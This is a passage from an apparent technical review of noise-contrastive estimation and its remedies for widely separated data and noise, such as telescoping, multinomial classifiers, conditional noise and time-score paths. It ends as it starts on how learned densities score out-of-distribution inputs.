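To test how the method scales, they raised the number of sources, and with it the dimension n, from 10 to 80. With one noise point per data point (ν = 1), the error grew faster with dimension than that of maximum likelihood. Increasing ν in proportion to n countered this. With ν between n/2 and n, the error stayed at about two to four times that of maximum likelihood for a normalised model. In 80 dimensions, this means 40 to 80 noise points per data point. The same rule would require more than 1,500 for a colour image with 3,072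 numbers, but that is a long extrapolation from well-behaved artificial data whose covariance the noise matched.

### Rival estimators

Other estimators for unnormalised models also trade accuracy against computing time. Gutmann and Hyvärinen compared NCE with four of them.

| Method | How it handles the normalising constant |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo maximum likelihood | Estimates Z by averaging p⁰/p_n over noise samples and puts the result into the likelihood |
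| Contrastive divergence | Approximates the gradient of the log-likelihood with samples from short Markov chains that start at the data points |
| Persistent contrastive divergence | Does the same, but continues each chain from where it stopped at the previous update |
| Score matching | Fits the slope of the log-density with respect to x, which does not depend on Z |

The data were 8,000 observations from a ten-dimensional ICA model, with 100 random mixing matrices. NCE and Monte Carlo likelihood used the same Gaussian noise, with ν ranging from 1 to 1,000.

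With Laplace sources, NCE gave the best accuracy for a given computing time. Monte Carlo likelihood did worse because the Gaussian noise has lighter tails than the data. A noise sample far from the centre can therefore have a huge ratio p⁰/p_n and dominate the estimate of Z. In NCE, the ratio enters through the classifier's output, which lies between 0 and 1. Score matching had a large error, probably because the Laplace log-density has a kink at zero that Gutmann and Hyvärinen had to smooth.

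The ranking changed when the sources followed the smoother logistic distribution. NCE and Monte Carlo likelihood performed equally well, and both kinds of contrastive divergence gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computing time than NCE. Score matching reached its final accuracy about 20 times faster than NCE did, though NCE could eventually reach a smaller error if ν was large enough. Given enough time, NCE and both kinds of contrastive divergence came close to maximum likelihood on both datasets.

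The comparison has several weaknesses, most of which Gutmann and Hyvärinen acknowledge. They chose the step sizes for contrastive divergence using the true parameters, which are unknown in real applications. Contrastive divergence also used small random batches, while the optimiser for the other methods used all the data at every step. Gaussian noise is not the best choice for NCE or Monte Carlo likelihood when the data have heavy tails. Gutmann and Hyvärinen also warn that results may differ in very high dimensions. The results favour NCE for heavy-tailed data, but not in general.

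### Should the noise resemble the data?

Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend using noise that resembles the data in some respect, such as its covariance, and as many noise samples as the computer can handle. They argue that if the noise differs too much from the data, the classification may be so easy that the model learns little about the data's structure.

Chehab and colleagues show that the best noise distribution is generally not the data distribution. They also count computation differently. They assume that data are plentiful and computing time is scarce, so they fix the total number of points, T = T_d + T_n, and every noise point takes the place of a data point. For a normalised model and noise with the same distribution as the data, the error is then proportional to (1 + ν)²/(νT), which is smallest at ν = 1. The table compares the two ways of counting.

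| ν | Error relative to maximum likelihood on the same data | Error relative to ν = 1 with the same total number of points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 25.5 |

The advice to use as much noise as possible suits a user with a limited dataset, but it is poor advice for someone who could use the same computing time on fresh data. In the Gaussian examples, when the noise differed from the data, the best share of noise was usually below one half.

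As for the noise distribution itself, Chehab and colleagues could not find the optimum in general but derived it for two limiting cases: when ν is very large, and when the noise differs only slightly from the data. In both, the noise density that minimises the error in the parameters is

p_n(x) ∝ p_d(x) · ‖I_F⁻¹ g(x)‖,

where the bars denote the length of the vector. This is the data density, reweighted towards points where the model's log-density is most sensitive to its parameters. With a single unknown parameter, it reduces to p_d(x) multiplied by the absolute value of the score.

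For a zero-mean Gaussian with unknown variance θ, the formula gives noise proportional to exp(−x²/2θ)·|x² − θ|. If θ = 1, the noise density has its main peak at 0, falls to zero at −1 and 1, and has lower peaks near −1.73 and 1.73. Slightly increasing the variance lowers the Gaussian's density in the middle and raises it in the tails, but leaves it almost unchanged at −1 and 1, so points there provide almost no information about the variance.

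If the noise, like the data, must be a zero-mean Gaussian and ν = 1, the best noise variance is 3.84 times that of the data. The covariance formula given earlier then gives an error about 1.38 times that of maximum likelihood, compared with 2 times for noise with the same distribution as the data. When the unknown is the mean, the best Gaussian noise of the same variance is centred a fixed distance to one side of the data. When the unknown is a weak positive correlation between two variables, the best noise has a negative correlation.

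Chehab and colleagues also conjecture that when there is very little noise, the best noise distribution shrinks to isolated points, such as −√5 and √5 when estimating the variance of a Gaussian with θ = 1. This appears to contradict the requirement that noise be present wherever there are data. They interpret the result as a first approximation to where a few noise points would be most useful.

These results are difficult to apply to a detector. The 2022 analysis treats the normalising constant as known and considers only the error in large samples. Its numerical examples are Gaussians in one or two dimensions with one unknown parameter. The optimal noise also depends on the data density and its score, which the user is trying to learn.

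*Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvarinen, 2023) extended the analysis to unnormalised models. If the constant is the only unknown, noise with the same distribution as the data is best. In the uniform example, noise between 0 and 1 would put every noise point inside the interval and leave no error in c. If another parameter is also unknown, the reweighting formula still holds for large ν, with c included among the parameters. Including c brought the best noise closer to the data in the Gaussian examples.

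The claims in the 2023 paper are also more cautious about the benefits. The optimal noise may be hard to sample from, and the gain over noise equal to the data can be modest. For normalised models, noise equal to the data gives an error (1 + 1/ν) times the smallest possible, so no other noise can reduce the error by more than a fraction 1/(1 + ν), which is one half at ν = 1 and one eleventh at ν = 10. Noise that resembles the data therefore remains a sensible target, even if it is not optimal. Most users of NCE on images start with noise much further from the data, and have more to gain from bringing it closer than from reweighting it.

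### Why the logistic loss

NCE trains its classifier with the logistic loss, but other losses can also recover a density. Chehab and colleagues describe a family of them based on Bregman divergences, which measure the mismatch between density ratios. The differences between these losses are easiest to see when the shape p⁰ is known and only Z has to be estimated.

| Loss | Resulting estimate of Z | Behaviour when the tails differ |
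|---|---|---|
| KL | Average of p⁰/p_n over the noise | Infinite error if the noise has lighter tails than the data |
| Reverse KL | One divided by the average of p_n/p⁰ over the data | Infinite error if the noise has heavier tails |
| Exponential | Average of √(p⁰/p_n) over the noise, divided by the average of √(p_n/p⁰) over the data | Error usually finite, but the loss can overflow numerically |
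| Logistic (NCE) | No explicit formula | Error usually finite, and the loss is numerically stable |

The KL loss gives the importance sampling estimate, which uses only the noise points. Importance sampling is a standard way to compute an integral from samples of another distribution. The reverse KL loss gives the reverse importance sampling estimate, which uses only the data. NCE uses both the noise points and the data, and its estimate approaches importance sampling as ν grows and reverse importance sampling as ν shrinks.

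The logistic loss also has a theoretical advantage. According to Chehab and colleagues, Masatoshi Uehara and colleagues proved in 2018 that it gives the smallest large-sample error of any loss in this family, for any fixed noise distribution and noise ratio. The result is plausible because the logistic loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels, and maximum likelihood is usually the most efficient way to fit a probability model. The proof does not cover small samples or models that cannot represent the data density.

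Statisticians and physicists had arrived at the same estimate of Z by other routes. Martino (2026), in *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling*, reviews these connections. Setting the derivative of J with respect to Z to zero gives

Z = { average over the noise of p⁰/(p⁰ + νZp_n) } / { average over the data of p_n/(p⁰ + νZp_n) }.

Z appears on both sides, so one starts with a guess, computes the right-hand side and repeats with the result until the value settles. This procedure is the optimal form of bridge sampling, a method that estimates a normalising constant from samples of two distributions. It is closely related to Bennett's acceptance-ratio method, which physicists use to calculate differences in free energy. With one unknown constant, it also coincides with reverse logistic regression, a technique for estimating several normalising constants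 at once. The equivalence holds only when the shape is fixed. NCE has the advantage of learning the shape at the same time as Z.

Martino also shows that an arbitrary loss can give the wrong estimate of Z. A loss is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest when the classifier outputs the true probability. The squared error, (1 − h)² on data points and h² on noise points, meets this condition and leads to a valid estimate. A loss of 1/h on data points and 1/(1 − h) on noise points does not meet it. For a fixed shape, the resulting estimate approaches Z/√ν as the sample grows, which is 32% of the correct value at ν = 10.

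In *A unified approach for estimation of unnormalized models via Stein operators*, Nagai and Yano (2026) place NCE in a still wider class of proper scoring rules. The class includes score matching and pseudolikelihood, which replaces the joint density with the probabilities of each variable given all the others. Each of these rules leads to a Stein operator, a transformation that turns any suitable function of x into one whose average under the model is zero. For each parameter, they define a "Stein score" as the function that the operator turns into the negative of the ordinary score. They prove that an estimator in the class is as efficient as maximum likelihood exactly when the Stein scores and the ordinary scores are linear combinations of each other.

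For NCE, the Stein score is the ordinary score minus a constant, divided by P(x), the probability that a point at x is noise. As ν grows, P approaches 1 and the two scores coincide, which agrees with the 2012 result for normalised models. The scores are also proportional when the noise equals the data, because P is then constant. Nagai and Yano use the exact average over the noise distribution, so their formula lacks the factor 1 + 1/ν, which comes from drawing a finite noise sample. They caution that the formula does not by itself prove NCE efficient, because it treats the normalising constant as a function of the other parameters instead of a free parameter. The two scores differ most when P varies widely across the data, as it does if the noise covers some regions of the data well and hardly reaches others.

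## What goes wrong when data and noise are far apart, and the remedies

A Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as a set of photographs produces samples that look nothing like photographs, so a classifier can tell the two apart almost every time without learning much about which photographs are common or rare. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this the density-chasm problem. A density chasm is a gap between two distributions so wide that a classifier reaches almost perfect accuracy even with a poor estimate of their density ratio.

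### The density chasm

In experiments by Rhodes and colleagues, classifiers estimated density ratios well when the KL divergence from the data to the noise was below about 20 nats, but above that their estimates were often badly wrong. Two distributions in a high-dimensional space can easily be hundreds of nats apart.

The error formula for NCE makes such a limit plausible, because a data point adds information only in proportion to P, its probability of being noise. When data and noise are 20 nats apart, a typical data point has a density ratio of e²⁰, or about 485 million, so with ν = 1 its P is about two in a billion. Extra noise samples do not help much until ν reaches the hundreds of millions.

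Rhodes and colleagues isolated the problem in one dimension, using data from a Gaussian with σ = 10⁻⁶ and noise from a Gaussian with σ = 1, both centred on zero. Their classifier had one unknown parameter and could represent the true ratio exactly, and they found the minimum of the loss by grid search. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the minimum was still far from the true parameter. The error had to come from the finite sample, since the experiment had ruled out the model and the optimiser.

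The data density exceeds the noise density only within about 5 × 10⁻⁶ of zero, and there is about a 4% chance that any of 10,000 noise points falls there. The nearest noise point is typically more than a hundred data standard deviations from the centre. Any curve that drops somewhere in that gap classifies every point correctly, so the sample hardly constrains the width of the data distribution.

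Larger samples reduce the error very slowly. In the experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, each tenfold increase in sample size reduced it by roughly the same small amount. This agrees with a theoretical result by McAllester and Stratos (2018), who found that estimates of the KL divergence based on density ratios need a sample size that grows exponentially with the divergence. The two Gaussians in the experiment are only 13.3 nats apart, so 20 nats is a rule of thumb, and some problems become hard below it.

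### A flat loss between two Gaussians

In *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) asked whether the difficulty would disappear with unlimited data. They studied a simple case where data and noise are one-dimensional Gaussians with σ = 1 and means a distance R apart. The model is also a Gaussian with σ = 1, and NCE has to learn its mean and log-constant.

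Their loss is −J/2 with ν = 1. If training starts with the model equal to the noise, the loss starts at ln 2, about 0.693. At the correct solution it is on the order of exp(−R²/8). The table shows how quickly this quantity shrinks as R grows. The last column gives the average number of draws from the data needed to get one point on the noise's side of the midpoint.

| R | KL divergence (nats) | exp(−R²/8) | Data points per one past the midpoint |
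|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.61 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.14 | 44 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.011 | 741 |
| 10 | 50 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 million |
| 20 | 200 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1.3 × 10²³ |

For R = 10, the loss falls almost to its minimum long before the model is right. A normalised model with mean 8 has a loss of about 0.00005, although the true mean is 10. From there the loss is nearly flat, so the gradient barely indicates where the minimum lies.

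Gradient descent moves the parameters by the gradient times a step size. The step size is usually at most one over the largest curvature of the loss, because longer steps could overshoot. Here the curvature at the starting point is at least R²/2, which limits the step size to 0.02 for R = 10. That is far too small where the loss is nearly flat. Liu and colleagues prove that the path to the solution must cross a ring around the solution where the gradient is exponentially small in R². Their argument implies that gradient descent needs at least about 300,000 steps for R = 10 and 4 × 10¹⁸ for R = 20, ignoring unknown constants. Maximum likelihood solves the same problem by averaging the data.

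Newton's method also needs exponentially many steps at its standard step size. It divides the gradient by the curvature, which could help where the loss is flat and both are tiny, but the standard step size is the ratio of the smallest curvature to the largest, which is exponentially small. Both proofs use the exact loss, as if the sample were unlimited. They cover only standard step sizes and do not rule out a better schedule.

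With a finite sample, the estimate can also diverge. In *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021) consider the same pair of Gaussians and a logistic regression whose slope should equal R. If every data point and noise point lies on the correct side of the midpoint, a steeper slope always increases the likelihood, so the best slope is infinite. In NCE the slope is the estimated mean, so that estimate would be infinite too. Choi and colleagues conclude that avoiding this requires a sample size exponential in the squared distance.

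### Steps of fixed length and an exponential loss

Liu and colleagues' first remedy is to divide the gradient by its length before each step, so that every step covers the same distance however flat the loss is. They prove that this normalised gradient descent comes within a distance δ of the solution in at most on the order of R⁶/δ² steps, which is polynomial in R instead of exponential.

For distributions other than this Gaussian, the guarantee also depends on how much the curvature differs between directions. If the loss is much flatter in one direction than in another, the gradient can point in a misleading direction, and normalising its length does not correct that. For the logistic loss, the paper bounds this imbalance well only when data and noise are fairly close.

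eNCE replaces the logistic loss with an exponential one, which is √(p_n/p_m) at each data point and √(p_m/p_n) at each noise point. At the solution, the curvature of this loss in every direction contains the factor ∫√(p_d p_n) dx, which measures the overlap of data and noise. This factor is 1 for identical distributions and exp(−R²/8) for two unit-variance Gaussians with means R apart. Because all directions share the factor, normalising the gradient cancels it. With the exponential loss and normalised gradients, gradient descent provably needs only a polynomial number of steps, however far apart data and noise are.

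The proof requires strong assumptions. Data, noise and model must all belong to the same exponential family, a class of densities whose logarithm is linear in the parameters, apart from the log-constant. The parameters must be bounded, and the information about the density in every direction of parameter space must be bounded both above and away from zero. The gradients must be exact. The design of a neural network trained on a finite set of images guarantees none of these conditions.

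In tests on Gaussians in 1 and 16 dimensions, with 100 updates, normalised gradient descent clearly beat ordinary gradient descent, and the exponential loss improved the result further. On MNIST digits, normalised steps also lowered the loss much faster over 2,000 updates. The MNIST comparison does not show whether the density was better, since the loss can be low even when the density ratio is poor.

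The remedy adds almost no computation per step and still yields a density along with its normalising constant. However, the exponential loss is less efficient than the logistic loss in large samples, and it can become numerically unstable when data and noise are far apart, which is when users need it most. Neither change, nor any optimiser, can recover information that the sample lacks. For R = 10, a dataset of 50,000 points would probably contain none past the midpoint.

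### Matched Gaussian noise in many dimensions

The noise is usually a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the data, which avoids such a gap between the means. Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE* that this choice can also fail, even for very simple data.

In their example, the d coordinates of a data point are independent, and each has a density proportional to exp(−x⁴/σ⁴), with σ chosen to make the variance 1. The noise is a standard Gaussian, so its mean and covariance match those of the data. In each coordinate, both densities have a single peak at zero, but the data density has a flatter top and lighter tails. In one dimension the two are hard to tell apart, with an overlap ∫√(p_d p_n) dx of 0.9905.

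Because the coordinates are independent, the overlap in d dimensions is 0.9905 to the power d. It is 0.47 for d = 80, about 7 × 10⁻⁵ for d = 1,000, and about 2 × 10⁻¹³ for the 3,072 numbers of a small colour image. Lee and colleagues show that the curvature of the NCE loss at its minimum shrinks exponentially with d. They also prove that, for large samples with equal numbers of data and noise points, the mean squared error of the estimate grows exponentially with d. This is the error at the exact minimum of the loss, so better optimisation cannot remove it.

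Gutmann and Hyvärinen's simulations seem to contradict this, since matched Gaussian noise and a large enough ν kept the error within a few times that of maximum likelihood in up to 80 dimensions. The difference in data is probably not the main explanation. Their data came from independent component analysis, a model that the theorem of Lee and colleagues does not cover. But for the Laplace sources in their four-source test, the overlap with the Gaussian is 0.985 per dimension, so it shrinks faster with dimension than in the theorem.

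More likely, 80 dimensions are too few to reveal the exponential growth. With 80 Laplace sources, the overlap is still 0.30 and the KL divergence only 5.8 nats. The example from the theorem adds about 0.032 nats per dimension and would reach 20 nats at around 630 dimensions. Gutmann and Hyvärinen also raised ν to between 40 and 80 at the top of their range, which compensates for an overlap of this size. In 3,072 dimensions, the example from the theorem is 97 nats from its noise, and a typical density ratio is about 10⁴², which is too large for any feasible ν to offset.

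### Telescoping through intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues replace the one easy classification with several hard ones. They place a chain of intermediate distributions between the noise, p₀, and the data, p_m, and write the density ratio as a product:

p_m(x)/p₀(x) = [p₁(x)/p₀(x)] · [p₂(x)/p₁(x)] · … · [p_m(x)/p_{m−1}(x)].

Every intermediate density appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they all cancel. If neighbouring distributions are close, a classifier can estimate each factor accurately. The procedure, telescoping density-ratio estimation, has four steps.

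1. Pair each data point x with a noise point z and mix them into a·x + √(1 − a²)·z, with a weight a between 0 and 1. Each value of a gives one intermediate dataset.
2. Train a classifier to separate each dataset from the next, using the logistic loss.
3. Convert each classifier's output into a density ratio.
4. Multiply the ratios together, and multiply the result by the noise density to get the data density.

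For two Gaussians with σ = 1 and means ten apart, the mixing in step 1 produces Gaussians with σ = 1 and mean 10a. Nine of these, evenly spaced between the original two, replace one divergence of 50 nats with ten of half a nat each. The ten add up to only 5 nats because the divergence grows with the square of the distance between the means.

On the one-dimensional problem with the very narrow Gaussian, telescoping with 100 samples gave a better estimate than a single classifier with 100,000 samples. For correlated Gaussians in up to 320 dimensions, the single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats, while telescoping remained accurate up to 80 nats.

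Rhodes and colleagues then fitted models to MNIST using three noise distributions of increasing quality: a Gaussian; a Gaussian copula, which fits each pixel's distribution separately and joins them with Gaussian dependence; and a neural spline flow. The table gives the average −log₂ density per pixel, in bits per dimension, so lower is better. "Own constant" figures use the normalising constant learned in training. For "resampled" figures, they estimated the constant again with annealed importance sampling, which moves samples gradually from the noise to the model.

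| Noise | Noise density alone | NCE, own constant | NCE, resampled | Telescoping, own constant | Telescoping, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.01 | 1.96 | 2.01 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.45 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Neural spline flow | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

With Gaussian noise, ordinary NCE learned almost nothing beyond the noise density. Telescoping improved on the same noise by 0.66 bits per dimension, or about 360 nats per image, which gives an idea of how far the noise was from the data. With copula noise, NCE appeared to improve on the noise when judged by its learned constant, but the resampled figure was worse than the noise alone, so a learned constant can make a failed fit look like a success. With the flow as noise, telescoping had little room to improve because the noise was already close to the data.

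Telescoping requires solving m classification problems instead of one, and computing m outputs for every new input. The classifiers share most of their network, which reduces the number of parameters. The user also has to choose how many intermediate datasets to create and how to mix data and noise in them. The number hardly mattered in the copula experiment, where anything from 5 to 30 changed the result by at most 0.03 bits. The mixing method mattered more, since mixing the images directly, instead of in the coordinates in which the noise is a standard Gaussian, raised the figure from 1.23 to 1.33 on a more conservative estimate. Telescoping still yields a density, including its normalizing constant, although errors in the individual factors can add up.

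### One classifier for all the distributions

Telescoping trains each classifier on two neighbouring datasets but evaluates all of them at the same input. A classifier from the noise end of the chain has seen only noisy mixtures, but its output for a clean image is still included in the product. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch but found no harm from it in their experiments, and they suspected that sharing parameters helped.

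*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) shows that telescoping can give inaccurate ratios when its classifiers are applied to samples unlike those they were trained on. Two of the co-authors, Rhodes and Gutmann, had earlier proposed telescoping. The test used two narrow Gaussians, with means −1 and 1 and standard deviations 0.1 and 0.2, and three intermediate distributions. Each of the four classifiers was accurate on samples like those it had trained on. On samples from the two original Gaussians, all four estimated ratios deviated from their true values, and so did their product.

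Their alternative trains one classifier on all the distributions at once. It has a class for the data, one for the noise and one for each auxiliary distribution. For class i it computes a number h_i(x), and with equally large classes it gives that class the probability

exp(h_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(h_j(x)).

The ideal classifier gives class i the probability p_i(x)/Σ_j p_j(x). Dividing the probabilities of two classes cancels the sums, which leaves

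ln[p_i(x)/p_j(x)] = h_i(x) − h_j(x).

The log-density of the data is therefore the log-density of the noise plus the difference between the outputs for data and noise. This equation holds wherever any of the distributions has density, because every sample helps train every output. The auxiliary distributions do not have to form a chain. In one dimension, Srivastava and colleagues used a single Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails that overlaps both Gaussians.

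The table compares estimates of the KL divergence, in nats. In the rows marked "shifted", the two distributions differ in their means as well as their correlations.

| Problem | True value | Single classifier | Telescoping | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| 1 dimension, wider gap | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 dimensions, shifted | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
| 160 dimensions, shifted | 136 | 25 | 69 | 134 |
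| 320 dimensions | 80 | 23 | 73 | 88 |
| 320 dimensions, shifted | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

The single classifier's estimate never exceeds 30 nats, whatever the true value, which fits the limit that Rhodes and colleagues observed. The multinomial method does much better than telescoping when the means differ. When the means are equal, both methods are off by about a tenth in 320 dimensions. The comparison may also understate how well telescoping works, because the telescoping model in the 2023 study reached accuracies of 91% and 85% on a test with images of characters, whereas Rhodes and colleagues reported more than 97% on the same task.

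The multinomial method needs only one network and used at most five auxiliary distributions, compared with up to 15 for telescoping on the high-dimensional problems. It yields a density if the noise density has a formula. Srivastava and colleagues give no bound on its error. The results also depend strongly on the auxiliary distributions, and the paper offers several recipes for these but no rule for choosing them.

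Their objection to telescoping is especially relevant to detection because an OOD input may resemble none of the intermediate datasets, and every factor in the product would then be an extrapolation. A heavy-tailed auxiliary distribution at least puts some training points outside the regions covered by the data and the noise. In one dimension, this kept the estimated ratio accurate between −12 and 12, far beyond both Gaussians. In an image space, no auxiliary sample could cover the space around the data and noise as thoroughly.

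A related idea is to bring data and noise closer together before classifying them. Choi and colleagues train an invertible network to map a mixture of the two samples to a standard Gaussian, then train the classifier on the transformed points. An invertible map multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point, so their ratio stays the same. This method improved the estimates for two Gaussians in two dimensions. But Srivastava and colleagues point out that an invertible map cannot make the two distributions more alike, because it leaves the KL divergence between them unchanged. In their tests, the method estimated the divergence at about 15 nats when the true value was 200.

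### Noise made from the data

Another way to avoid a chasm is to generate noise that is always close to the data. Ceylan and Gutmann do this in *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models* (2018). Each noise point y is a perturbed copy of a data point x, for instance x plus a little Gaussian noise. The classifier receives the pair and has to decide which of the two is the original. If a perturbation from x to y is as likely as one from y to x, the probability that x is the original is

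h = p⁰(x) / [p⁰(x) + p⁰(y)],

where p⁰ is the unnormalised model. For the model exp(−x²/2) with x = 1 and y = 1.2, for example, h is 0.607/(0.607 + 0.487), or about 0.55. The task stays hard however many dimensions the data have, provided the perturbation is small enough, and the user does not need to design a noise distribution for the whole space.

In exchange, the method gives up estimating the normalising constant, Z. Multiplying p⁰ by any number leaves h unchanged, so training provides no information about Z. The model is therefore unnormalised unless the user estimates Z separately. This does not matter for flagging inputs, because a constant factor does not change their order. Ordinary NCE estimates Z as a by-product of training, which *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (2021) singles out as an advantage over contrastive divergence and score matching.

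Perturbations can be too small or too large. Ceylan and Gutmann prove that a limiting case of their method is score matching, which fits only the slope of the log-density. *Generalised Score Matching on Convex Domains* (Shetty, Mahajan and Seelamantula, 2026) extends results of this kind to a family of conditional objectives, which become weighted forms of score matching as the perturbations shrink. The size and shape of the neighbourhood determine the weights. With very small perturbations, the method compares the density only between immediate neighbours, which gives little information about which of two separate clusters is more common. Large perturbations connect the clusters but make the classification easier again.

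### Noise that learns

Another remedy is to train a second model to generate noise that resembles the data. *Flow Contrastive Estimation of Energy-Based Models* (Ruiqi Gao and colleagues, 2019) uses a flow-based model for this. Training alternates between updating the energy-based model by NCE, with the current flow as noise, and updating the flow to make its samples harder to tell from the data. If the energy-based model is close to the data distribution, the flow update approximately reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence) between the flow and the data.

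*ICE-BeeM* (2020) describes the procedure as a min-max game, in which one model is trained to maximize an objective and the other to minimize it. A GAN has the same structure and the same risk of oscillation. But because a flow has a formula for its density, this procedure yields two densities, one from the flow and one from the energy-based model.

This approach requires training a second large network, subject to the architectural restrictions of flows, and passing every data and noise point through it. A version that needs less computation trains the flow once by maximum likelihood and then keeps it fixed. In that case, NCE improved the density from 1.12 bits per dimension to about 1.10, or by roughly 11 nats per image (last row of the MNIST table above). Most of the final model's information about digits therefore comes from the flow.

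### Continuous paths from noise to data

As the number of intermediate distributions in telescoping grows, the product of ratios turns into an integral. Let t run from 0 at the noise to 1 at the data, and let p_t be the density at time t. Then

ln p₁(x) = ln p₀(x) + ∫₀¹ ∂ₜ ln p_t(x) dt.

The integrand, called the time score, is the rate at which the log-density at a fixed point x changes as noise turns into data. If the distribution at time t is a Gaussian with σ = 1 and mean tR, so that the noise has mean 0 and the data has mean R, the time score is R(x − tR). With R = 10 and x = 10, it falls linearly from 100 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1. Its average is 50, which equals the log-ratio of the data density to the noise density at that point.

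Choi, Meng, Song and Ermon introduced this approach in 2022 and trained a neural network to predict the time score. No formula exists for the time score of real data, so they used an indirect objective that requires differentiating the network twice, which is slow. Yu, Klami and colleagues (2025), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths*, found a simpler target. Given the data point that a noisy sample came from, the sample's distribution is a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so its time score has a formula. The time score of the whole distribution at x is the average of these conditional time scores over all data points that could have led to x. A network that minimises the squared error against the conditional time scores learns this average.

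On MNIST, the new objective took 58 milliseconds per training step, compared with 347 for the older one, and reached 1.26 bits per dimension, compared with 1.30. The basic version failed to train on these images, so Yu and colleagues had the network predict one contribution per dimension and added them up.

The gain in speed is more certain than the gain in accuracy. A density from this method integrates to one only with unlimited data and perfect training. The accuracy gain of 0.04 bits corresponds to about 22 nats per image, so an error of that size in the logarithm of the normalizing constant would erase it. Nobody can yet confirm the constant on images. When Yu and colleagues tried to check it with annealed importance sampling, the estimates of its logarithm ranged from −1,100 to 650, depending on a setting of the sampler.

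They also prove a bound on the KL divergence between the true density and the estimate. One part of the bound comes from errors in the time score, and the other from replacing the integral with a sum over K points in time. The second error appears in the Gaussian example, where averaging the time score over t = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 gives 45 instead of 50, and averaging over a hundred points gives 49.5.

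Each new input requires a pass through the network at every one of these points, so a detector that scores many inputs needs a lot of computation. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) identifies this integration as the main bottleneck and replaces it with a weighted sum that uses the same precomputed weights for every input. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) describes paths with added Gaussian noise that make the estimate more stable, and *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) proposes a criterion for choosing among paths.

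In *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics*, Antipov, Palma and colleagues (2026) avoid a path between the two distributions. They train one flow model to represent cells under different experimental conditions, with every condition starting from the same Gaussian. To compare two conditions, they follow a single trajectory from a cell's measurements back to the Gaussian and add up the changes in the log-ratio along the way. This replaces two separate density calculations, each with its own errors. The resulting ratio between the two learned distributions shows which condition a cell is more likely under, but not how common such cells are under either.

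### Classifying noise levels

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. Most of them learn only the slope of the log-density with respect to x at each noise level, which is enough to generate samples but can give a wrong picture of the density. Suppose 30% of the data lie close to −1 and 70% close to 1, with almost nothing in between. Near each cluster, the slope is almost the same as if the shares were equal. A model can therefore match the slopes almost perfectly and still get the relative heights of the clusters wrong, an error known as mode blindness.

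To correct this, OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026) return to classification in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*. They add noise of N different strengths to the data and train a classifier to recognise the strength from the noisy sample. As in the multinomial method, the probability of each strength is its model density divided by the sum of the densities for all strengths. With the clusters at −1 and 1, these probabilities do depend on the shares of 30% and 70%, because strong noise blurs the clusters together and weak noise does not.

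Telescoping can recover the share of data in each distant cluster only if the noise levels are well apart. OuYang and colleagues prove that, as the gap between two levels shrinks, the classification loss becomes the squared error of the time score, the derivative of the log-density with respect to the noise level. At low noise levels, the time score is nearly as insensitive to these shares as the slope of the log-density is. Smaller steps make each classification more accurate, but they can also remove the information about how distant clusters compare.

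Classification alone does not determine the densities, because multiplying the densities of all levels by the same function of x leaves every class probability unchanged. In NCE the known noise density rules this out, but in the new method the densities at all levels are unknown. OuYang and colleagues add the usual diffusion loss on the slopes and prove that only the true densities minimize the two losses combined. If the density at the strongest noise level is known, training can also use it, which brings the method closer to ordinary NCE.

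On mixtures of 40 Gaussians in 128 dimensions, the combined training gave a classification loss of 4.4, compared with 384 for the slopes alone and 21 for slopes plus time scores. The new method trains on this loss directly, so the comparison favours it. A stronger test compared the learned log-densities with the exact ones along a path between two Gaussian mixtures, also in 128 dimensions, and only the new method agreed closely along the whole path. Adding the classification loss also moved an estimate of the free energy of a small molecule in water from 27.30 to 29.02, closer to the reference value of 29.43.

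Each training step takes N + 1 network evaluations per noise level instead of two, so with two levels the method needs one extra evaluation. The method learns a free constant for each level but does not force the densities to integrate to one, so its output is best treated as an unnormalised model, which is enough for ranking inputs. OuYang and colleagues tested it on Gaussian mixtures and molecular systems, and left images to future work.

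## Turning the learned density into a decision about an input

A single model trained by NCE yields four candidate detection scores. These scores can rank inputs differently, and two of them can rate an input as almost certainly normal even when it is far from all the training data.

### Four candidate scores

| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Log-density | ln p_m(x) = ln p⁰(x) + c | How densely the data lie around x |
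| Unnormalised log-density | ln p⁰(x) | The same, apart from a constant |
| Log-ratio | G(x) = ln p_m(x) − ln p_n(x) | How much denser the data are than the noise at x |
| Classifier probability | h(x) = 1/[1 + ν exp(−G(x))] | Probability that x is data rather than noise |

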